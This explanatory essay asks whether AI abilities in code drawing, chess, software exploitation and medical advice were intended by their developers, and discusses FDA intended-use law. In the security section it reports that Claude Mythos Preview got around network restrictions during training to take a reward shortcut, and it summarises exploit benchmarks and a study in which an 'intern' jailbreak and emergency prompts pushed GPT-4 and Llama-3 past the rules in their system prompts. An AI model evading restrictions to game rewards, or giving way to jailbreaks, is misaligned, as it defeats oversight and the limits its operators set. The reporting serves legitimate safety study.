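It is unclear whether the unicorn belongs in the expectations row, because Microsoft researchers published it but OpenAI built the model. OpenAI already knew that its models could write code, and programs that draw pictures are code. OpenAI might have predicted that GPT-4 could draw simple objects, even if no one there had thought of a unicorn.

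By late 2026, drawing through code is within scope by every standard for at least some models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* advertises stronger visual judgement in the renderings and games the model builds. It also reports a score of 95.9% on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, up from 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who want 3D models or web graphics now have a reason to choose one language model over another.

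A model can be unreliable at a skill its developers intended it to have. *Vision2Code* (2026) tested whether nine models that accept images could write code to reproduce a given picture. They did fairly well on charts and graphs, but struggled with chemistry, scientific diagrams, page layouts and 3D scenes. If a model is sold for technical drawing, these are failures within its intended scope, just as a wrong sum is for a model sold for arithmetic.

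Chinchilla's compression of images is a stronger example of exceeding in breadth than GPT-2's French or GPT-3's Python, because the training text for those two models included at least some French and Python. Delétang and colleagues, who mostly worked at the company that had built Chinchilla, called it surprising that models trained mainly on text could compress images and sound so well. Image compression is also the least useful ability discussed so far. Nobody would keep a 140-gigabyte language model to store photographs, so by the selection standard this ability has remained outside the intended scope, while drawing through code has moved inside it.

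## Playing chess better than the games it learned from

Chinchilla's compression of images was a matter of breadth. Chess is a better test of level, because the people whose games a model learns from have numerical ratings, and the model can earn one too. In the Elo system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, and a player can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

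Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91. A model plays at a higher level than its examples if it learns only from games by players below a certain rating and then plays above that rating.

### Completing a game record

Until 2023, the neural networks that played chess well had been built to play it. Developers gave the network the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, as Nicholas Carlini wrote in September 2023, and then trained it by reinforcement learning against itself. That month OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions in English, and users soon found that it played chess roughly as well as a skilled human.

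The model played chess by continuing the start of a game record. Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), which has a header with the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". To continue the record, the model has to write the next move.

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) used a $100 budget to have four OpenAI models play 878 games against a reduced-strength version of the chess engine Stockfish and a program that moves at random.

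| Model | How it takes input | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Continues a text | 88 of 573 | about 1750 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 56 of 179 | about 1300 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 45 of 53 | too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 | Continues a text | 72 of 73 | too few legal games |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1750 would score about 93% against one rated 1300. Memorised games can't explain this result. Seventy-three of the games began with ten random moves, which quickly lead to positions nobody has recorded. Even so, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made only legal moves in 71 of those games.

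Many of the model's errors came from predicting how a game record would continue. Against Stockfish, 70 games ended with an illegal move, and in 49 of these the model wrote "1-0", meaning White had won. It was nearly always playing Black, usually in a hopeless position, where a human player would resign and the record would stop. The header in Acher's prompt also gave the result as 1-0 from the start, which made a loss for Black a reasonable prediction.

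Acher concludes that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. Willison (2024) reports a related theory from the blogger Dynomight that turning a game into a conversation makes the moves worse. Dynomight got better chess from GPT-4o by changing the prompt. Neither theory can be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003 also continues text and almost never finished a game without an illegal move. The models may have seen very different amounts of chess in training.

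### Choosing games by strong players

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), a paper on training strong models with answers from weaker ones, uses chess puzzles as one of its tests. According to its appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games with players rated 1800 or higher.

This concerns GPT-4, so it doesn't establish what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from, though OpenAI may have used the same collection for both. If it did, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was probably slightly weaker than the weakest players whose games it learned from. The comparison is rough because ratings from different chess sites and federations don't match, and Acher's estimate has a margin of about 50 points. A rating of 1750 is impressive for a text model, but it isn't evidence that the model played better than its examples.

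It is also hard to call chess an accident if somebody at OpenAI set a minimum rating for the games. The developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 collected web pages that happened to contain French or Python, but filtering games by the players' strength has no obvious purpose except to get better chess. Carlini describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as designed just to write English text, which fits how OpenAI presented the product but may be misleading about the data.

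OpenAI may have included chess data hoping to improve the model's planning or reasoning in general, much as developers train on code partly for reasons unrelated to software. Even then, chess would be a skill that the developers deliberately taught.

The result also didn't surprise everyone at OpenAI. A member of its technical staff had apparently already said publicly that its model played at about 1800 and that nothing had been published. By the standard of expectations, chess looked unintended mainly to people outside the company. The answer is different by the selection standard, because chess is hardly a reason to adopt one of these models when free chess engines are far stronger.

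### Outplaying the teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, from scratch on human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The models learned only by predicting the next character of a PGN record. The researchers gave them no board, rules or player ratings.

The researchers trained three models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

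The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating nearer 1450. Even at 1450, the first model would score about 93% against the best players it had learned from. The third model did not play better than the players it had learned from.

The first two models did this only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it picks one. It is usually written τ, and it changes each probability *p* to

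*p*^(1/τ) / (the sum of *p*^(1/τ) over all the options).

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely option, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks it.

Suppose that in some position every player plays the best move 40% of the time and each of three bad moves 20% of the time. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 20%.

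| Temperature | Best move (%) | Each bad move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.1 |

At a temperature of 1, the model plays exactly as well as the players. At a temperature near 0, it finds the best move every time, although no player does so more than 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The model has learned how often players choose each move, and picking the most likely move filters out the mistakes that the players don't share.

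The paper proves that, in its idealised setting, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best teacher. The model reproduces the average of the teachers' choices, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's.

They also prove that a low temperature can help when each teacher is good at something different. Take five players who each know the best move in a different fifth of all positions, and who choose at random among 30 legal moves in the rest. Averaged over the five, the best move in any position has a probability of

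1/5 + 4/5 × 1/30 ≈ 22.7%,

while each of the others has about 2.7%. Four of the five players are guessing, yet the likeliest move is always right. In this case the model combines knowledge that no single player has.

Acher's games fit this account. With illegal moves counted as losses, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had an estimated rating of 1742 at a temperature of 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

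### Mistakes that voting can't remove

In real games, unlike in the 40% example, the model's likeliest move was usually not the best one. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 from 1 to 0.001, it chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. Those few positions probably matter most, because one blunder can lose a game that a weak player has otherwise played reasonably well.

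Voting removes only the mistakes that players don't share. If half of them fall for the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model at a low temperature will make the same mistake as the first group every time. It would do better at a temperature of 1, where it would play the best move about 40% of the time. A move that no player favours won't be the model's most likely move either, however good it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

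They suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make more similar choices. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player with random mistakes added, whereas a 1500 player's mistakes are less random. They did find less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups, but they could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The first two models also ended up at about the same level despite learning from different players, so the third may have failed partly because such a small network can learn only so much.

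Chess was within the scope of these models, because the researchers built them to play it and were trying to beat the ratings in the data. A model can therefore outperform its examples while doing exactly what its developers wanted.

### Predicting a player and being one

Zhang and colleagues explain how a model can beat its teachers using only what at least one of them knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) makes a different argument, that predicting text may require more ability than its writers had. He thinks the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet exceeds the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

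His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone who writes "10403, 101, 103" only has to multiply 101 by 103. A model reading from left to right gets the product first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which for large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Its loss is lower if it can factor the product, even if the person who wrote the list could not have.

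Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that the training task is harder than being a human. He adds that it would be surprising if a system trained on it ended up thinking like a human.

Critics accepted that the difficulty of prediction doesn't stop at the human level, but disputed this conclusion. One objection is that the difficulty of being human has no such limit either. Life can present problems that no human can solve, so prediction isn't harder than being human just because humans couldn't do it perfectly. Another is that the name GPT covers both a system in training and the finished model that generates text. Even if training consists of prediction, "simulator" may be a better word for a finished model that can continue a text in the manner of many writers.

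Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person also predicts what their senses will report next. If so, knowing the training task is not enough to tell what abilities a person or a model will develop.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that nothing in the objective limits a model to human skill. But as the graph puzzle and long multiplication showed, training may not find an ability even when the objective rewards it. For example, predicting a list of large primes rewards factoring, but the list offers no easy way to learn it.

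A model can also have an ability without displaying it. A perfect predictor trained on games by players rated 1000 might need to understand the position much better than they do to foresee which blunder they will make. But at a temperature of 1 it would make their blunders as often as they do, because those are the right predictions. Codex had a similar problem when it continued buggy code with more bugs. A lower temperature removes some of the blunders, but only by choosing the players' most common move, so any better move the model had found would still not appear.

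### General models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, eight general models competed in a chess tournament on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind helped set up. They received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that OpenAI's o3 won.

A language model could beat other language models at chess and still play poorly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first had each model play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, won an average of 45.4% of their games. Other models won 0.7%, and lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. Against a chess engine, o3 on its low setting earned a rating of only 758.

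In Acher's test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had won 44 of 61 games against a random opponent, drawn one and made an illegal move in the other 16. Kolasani and colleagues set their models a different task. They withheld the record of earlier moves, which is the form of chess a text predictor has learned best, and made the models request the board or a list of legal moves through separate commands.

Scores have since risen considerably. In February 2026, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess ratings, well ahead of the previous generation. Kelly describes their play as pattern recognition and intuition, and points to chess concepts such as king safety in their written reasoning. That reasoning is weak evidence of how they choose moves, since Claude said it added numbers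 by the schoolbook method when it was using a different one.

By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon was the top language model on an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, with a rating of 2243. It had played only 13 games, and its error range was 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra, on its high setting, was rated 1996 after 61 games. These are strong amateur ratings, well below those of grandmasters. The best model that doesn't reason before it moves was still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released more than three years earlier, with a rating of 1643.

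Several newer models appear on the leaderboard with and without written reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic call thinking.

| Model | Rating with thinking (high setting) | Rating without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 | 487 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 645 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 378 | 103 |

Thinking helped all four models, but newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5 played far worse than GPT-5.1, so chess skill does not seem to necessarily improve as models get better at other things. Some models also still have trouble with the rules. Acher's *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* reports that both versions of GPT-5 made an illegal move after a simple sequence of four moves, though this was a single example chosen to trip them up.

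### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can make a move more likely because an engine rates it highly or the model goes on to win, even if no player in the data favoured it. This avoids the limit on voting, as long as the model sometimes plays the move. Engines trained against themselves became stronger than any human this way.

*ChessArena* (2025) applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It first trained the model to imitate text about chess and the move analyses of larger models, using Stockfish to check their quality. It then used reinforcement learning on Lichess positions, balanced between the opening, middle and end of the game. The model's performance came close to that of much larger reasoning models. Because it had already learned from stronger players in the first stage, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

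The ratings of the leading models are harder still to explain. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may have taught them to check several moves ahead in writing, which would help at chess even if no developer had rewarded chess moves. They may also have learned from more games, or from rewards for chess itself. New puzzles can at least reduce the role of memory. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* uses 100 program-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with one best move. A high score would be good evidence that a model can find strong moves in unfamiliar positions, but it would not show which stage of training taught it to do so.

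## Finding software vulnerabilities

Outsiders can only guess which stage of training taught a model to play chess, but Anthropic has made a public claim about how one of its models gained its computer security skills. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, meaning the ability to work for a long time without help.

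To find a vulnerability, a model has to spot a flaw that an attacker could use, and to exploit it, the model has to write something that uses the flaw, for example to take control of the program. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at both, especially at exploiting vulnerabilities.

Even if Anthropic's statement is accurate, Mythos Preview is only indirect evidence about next-token prediction, because the general improvements may have come largely from post-training.

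### What the tests measured

Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview on about 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They ran each model once per entry point and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first step 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once, and neither went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two steps and a handful at the next two. It also took complete control of ten fully up-to-date programs, about one for every 700 entry points.

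Anthropic designed and ran that test itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Software then checks the model's exploit for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. Mythos Preview reached the top level, where an attacker can run any code within V8, in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model reached that level with the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), though one did in two cases with its own harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

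The UK government's AI Security Institute tested longer attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). The test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

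The most widely quoted comparison needs more caution. In tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reports in its system card that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and that the test left out several of the browser's normal defences. According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), the success rate dropped to 4.4% without those bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models, and could exploit four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The 181 exploits are good evidence that it was reliable, but little evidence that it could exploit a wide range of bugs.

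### What "explicitly" leaves out

Anthropic's statement most naturally means that nobody at the company built training tasks to teach the model to break into software. The model could still have learned a great deal about security from its training text, since the web contains bug reports, security advisories and detailed accounts of past attacks. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They also write that the techniques Mythos Preview used were well understood, although the vulnerabilities and some combinations of techniques were new.

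Rewarding a model for working code also teaches it many of the skills needed to find vulnerabilities. To make a program pass its tests, the model has to work out what the code does, find where it goes wrong, and try again when a fix fails. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

The model may also have practised hacking that no one had set as a task. Anthropic's system card reports that in about 0.01% of training episodes, it got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. At that rate, this would happen 10,000 times in 100 million episodes. If these episodes earned a reward, training encouraged this kind of hacking. It is unclear how much the model learned from this, because the same trick may have worked repeatedly.

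By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) calls that model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The phrase mentions finding flaws but not exploiting them, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

In April, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's security skills during training, ITPro reported. By July, it had announced that it "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as quoted by Willison.

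| Model | Developer's description of its security training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Directly trained to find vulnerabilities | At most 16 of the 32 network steps on average |
| Mythos Preview | Not explicitly trained | 22 of the 32 steps on average |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic tried to reduce the skills | Roughly level with Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks | Close to Mythos 5 at finding, far behind at exploiting |

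The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex follows from the AI Security Institute's ranking, which put Opus 4.6 second. Direct training evidently did not make GPT-5.3-Codex a better attacker than Opus 4.6. It may still have helped, since the models differ in many other ways and the network test involves much more than finding flaws in code.

Anthropic's claim that it avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 5 is stronger than its April claim that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for security. Avoiding such tasks requires finding them and leaving them out. Under the April claim, a large collection of programming problems could still have included some, though the difference in wording doesn't prove that Mythos Preview trained on them.

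### Could weaker models have done it?

Critics have mostly challenged Anthropic's examples rather than its account of training. If a cheaper model can find the same flaws, or if Mythos Preview reproduced them from its training data, then the examples show less ability that needs explaining.

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested the first possibility. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty part of FreeBSD, an operating system in which Mythos Preview had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. They did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, and only one model fully explained it.

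Giving a model the right piece of code removes much of the work, as Fort acknowledges. Mythos Preview had to find that piece among many files. The small models also had trouble recognising safe code. When AISLE showed six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, they reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that reports vulnerabilities in most code will catch the real flaw too. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model* (2026), says that small models could find the FreeBSD flaw without a hand-picked piece of code. That is better evidence for AISLE's position, though a fair comparison would also need the number of false alarms.

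The charge that Mythos Preview remembered the answer has also been made about the flaw it found in FreeBSD. The flyingpenguin post points out that FreeBSD's code shares an ancestor with an MIT program, and that MIT fixed the flaw in its version in 2007. The author says this fix was in Mythos Preview's training data and calls the discovery "retrieval".

Carlini and colleagues tested the model on previously unknown vulnerabilities because, they argued, it could not have seen them in its training data. The FreeBSD case shows a gap in this argument, because a description of nearly the same flaw could have been in the data even though nobody had reported the flaw in FreeBSD. Still, recognising an old mistake in a different program takes more than recall, and human experts do it too. The post also gives no evidence that the model relied on the MIT fix.

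In an email reply to the author, Nicholas Carlini confirmed that Mythos Preview had found the flaw, using a harness he had written and pointed at FreeBSD. He said the example was meant to show the exploit, not the discovery. This answers AISLE's first experiment reasonably well, because none of the small models produced a working exploit, and Fort agrees that Mythos Preview stands out at exploits. But outside researchers had already used Opus 4.6 to write two working FreeBSD exploits in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD published the flaw. This exploit was evidently within reach of a weaker model, though the researchers had the advisory to work from and FreeBSD lacked some common defences.

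The benchmarks are better evidence of a large difference, since Opus 4.6 never reached the top level of ExploitBench. Some results are also hard to explain by memorization. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) whose exploits became public only after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12. In one ExploitBench case, it carried out a plan that one of the benchmark's authors had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. The author knew of no public information about that approach.

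Less is known about how often Mythos Preview is wrong. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie call Anthropic's examples a "highlight reel" and ask how often the model flagged safe code. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic had already selected those reports for review. Carlini and colleagues say that a crash-detecting tool removes false alarms for the kind of flaw they mainly looked for, but the tool doesn't help with flaws that cause no crash.

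Schneier and Lie also expect the model to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as the software in medical devices and old banking systems. If they are right, the model's skill depends more on knowledge of particular programs than Anthropic's explanation suggests.

### Training with the relevant data left out

A developer could test where the skill came from by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without security writing or security tasks, and comparing how well they find and exploit vulnerabilities. If the filtered model did nearly as well, general skill would be enough, but if it failed, the security material must have mattered.

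*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities. They remained resistant to relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason with them.

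Security skills may be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of a particular biological virus. A model is unlikely to work out the virus's properties from general reading, so filtering the right documents out of its training data can keep the model from learning them. But someone who understands a program well enough can find a flaw in it without having read about that flaw. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove much of the data that teaches a model to read and debug code, which would make the model bad at programming.

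The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites early evidence that filtering works better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. Writing exploits is complex too, but how well filtering works may depend less on a task's complexity than on whether it requires uncommon facts. The update also notes that strong coding skills are highly valuable to legitimate users and can help attackers.

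Deciding which data to remove is also hard. A programmer who adds a missing check on input length may be doing routine maintenance, but the change also shows how a vulnerability arises. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filters are hard to get right for information with both harmless and harmful uses.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training separate parts of a model on separate subjects, so that a developer can turn one off. The cybersecurity data consists of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Nearly all the code is in the general data, which every version of the model learns from. Turning off the cybersecurity part could therefore show what the model learned from the papers, but the model might still have learned to find flaws from the code.

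It would also help to measure how much extra training restores the skill, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does for models of proteins. If a security-filtered model could write exploits after a little extra training, it must already have had most of the necessary skills. Anthropic's explanation would look much weaker if recovery took as much training as in the biology experiment.

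Opus 5 is the closest example of such an experiment on a leading model. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13. This is some evidence that general skill is enough to find flaws but not to exploit them. Exploiting them may also require practice on security tasks, but Anthropic has not said that cyber training is the only relevant difference between the two models. Opus 5's training data presumably also included plenty of security writing, since leaving out cyber tasks does not remove the subject from the data.

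The evidence from Opus 4.7 is mixed. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), thezvi describes it as more capable than Opus 4.6 in general but similar at security. Anthropic's attempt to limit its security skills may have worked, or general improvements may not always carry over to security. Opus 4.7 still has some of these skills, since it was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the 12 smart contracts.

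### Is this within the intended scope?

An exploit is a sequence of tokens, so writing one is within the intended scope of a model trained to predict the next token, unless that scope covers only prediction. Post-training expands the scope to include the tasks it rewarded. Anthropic's statement implies that breaking into software was not one of those tasks, but people outside the company can't check which tasks were rewarded.

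By the data standard, finding vulnerabilities is within scope, since people have published many examples of it. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview's level of skill is also within scope. It found flaws that reviewers had missed for decades, but it also searched on a scale that few reviewers could match. It found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others in about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total. The exploit plan that two experts had dismissed is better evidence of unusual skill, though it is a single case.

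Anthropic seems to have expected progress, but not this much. A month before the announcement, it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues say the new abilities emerged very quickly, but also that it "should be no surprise" that models are getting better at writing exploits. Whether Mythos Preview exceeded expectations depends on whether the expectation was for some improvement or for a particular score.

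These skills are within scope for Mythos Preview's partners, who have access to the model for cyber defence, under both the developer's documents and the selection standard. The system card classifies exploit development as a high-risk use with some legitimate purposes, and Anthropic does not block the partners from using the model for it.

Opus 5 is a clearer case of an unintended capability. Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks and, according to SecurityWeek, blocks it from generating exploits for users, but it can still write some. Although its exploits are worse than those of Mythos 5, they are outside its scope whether scope is defined by the developer's documents or by selection.

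## Medical advice and the legal meaning of intended use

Whether Anthropic meant Opus 5 to write exploits is mostly a question of how to describe the model, but for a product that gives medical advice, the maker's intention is a legal question that can decide whether a regulator must review the product before it is sold. In American law, an article is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, and software can qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, therefore needs a way to establish a product's intended use.

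### Intent in American device law

Section 801.4 of the federal food and drug regulations (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Labels, advertisements and statements can show this intent, and so can the product's design and the way the company distributes it. A company's knowledge that people use its product for something it never advertised can also count as evidence of intent.

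"Objective" refers to what a reasonable person would conclude from all the evidence, whatever the company says it intended. When the FDA last revised the rule, some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. The FDA refused because a seller could then escape regulation by saying nothing or by adding a false disclaimer (Federal Register, 2021).

Courts had already dealt with both tactics. One group of defendants sold synthetic marijuana labelled "not for human consumption". Others allegedly sold balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert with no label, and the court said the missing label might even strengthen the case against them. A glove manufacturer claimed it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for medical use.

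The FDA may leave a function out of its review of medical software if the company has locked it so that nobody can use it. The company must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. By analogy, a language model's hidden ability to diagnose pneumonia would not be enough to make diagnosis an intended use. The case for calling it one is stronger once the company offers that ability to users.

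Under the 2021 revision, a company's knowledge that health care providers are using its device in a new way cannot by itself prove intent if the FDA has already authorised the device or exempted it from review. People sometimes summarise this exception without its limits, as if knowledge of a use could never prove intent by itself. According to a footnote in the Federal Register, the exception does not protect products with no lawful medical use. A general chatbot that the FDA has never authorised is such a product, so its developer's knowledge that people use it for diagnosis can count as evidence of intent.

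### Telling a model not to act as a device

A company that wants to keep a general model outside the device rules could instruct it not to give the kind of advice that a device gives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this approach on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. They allowed it to offer information to support a health professional but told it not to give a specific diagnosis or directive, especially in an emergency.

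The researchers then made three requests in each of five medical specialties. The first was about preventive care, and the second was about an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a jailbreak, a message meant to talk the model out of its rules, in which the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. The researchers made each request five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. The table shows the percentage of answers that broke the rules, according to the preprint.

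| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency | 100 | 52 |
| Plea from an intern | 80 | 36 |

The jailbreak was unnecessary, since both models broke the rules more often when the user just described an emergency. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, because there were so few answers.

Llama-3's score for preventive care probably reflects Meta's whole product rather than the model alone. In four of the 25 answers, the model began to give device-like advice, which then disappeared and was replaced by an apology, apparently because of a separate filter.

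The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025 under a new title. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman says the models kept giving device-like advice even after the researchers showed them one or more examples of acceptable answers.

These results concern what the models wrote, not what OpenAI or Meta intended. They show that a written limit on a general model's purpose may have little effect on its behaviour. A company that knows this and still offers the model to doctors would struggle to rely on the written limit alone.

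Breaking the rules could sometimes help the patient. For the opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which reverses the effect of opioids. These are the right steps for a bystander, and a model that followed the rules would have withheld this advice. But not all the suggestions were clinically appropriate, although Weissman and colleagues say they were. Their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not reverse an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

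### The 2026 guidance and ChatGPT Health

The FDA revised its advice to software makers twice in January 2026. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets a law that exempts some software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
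3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It explains the basis of its recommendations well enough for the professional to review them independently.

A general model can fail the first condition when a user gives it an ordinary photograph. The FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if nobody took it for that purpose. A chatbot that interprets a holiday snapshot of a mole is therefore analysing a medical image, but whether the chatbot is a device still depends on what its maker intends.

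The fourth condition is hard to meet for a different reason. The FDA recommends that companies describe the data behind the software and the clinical studies that tested it, so that a doctor can judge whether the advice suits a particular patient. A developer can manage this for a program that predicts one disease, but the developer of a model trained on much of the web would struggle to do it for every disease a doctor might ask about.

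The revision relaxed the third condition. Software that gives a single recommendation still counts as a device, but the FDA says it will not enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and that the agency made them without asking for public comment.

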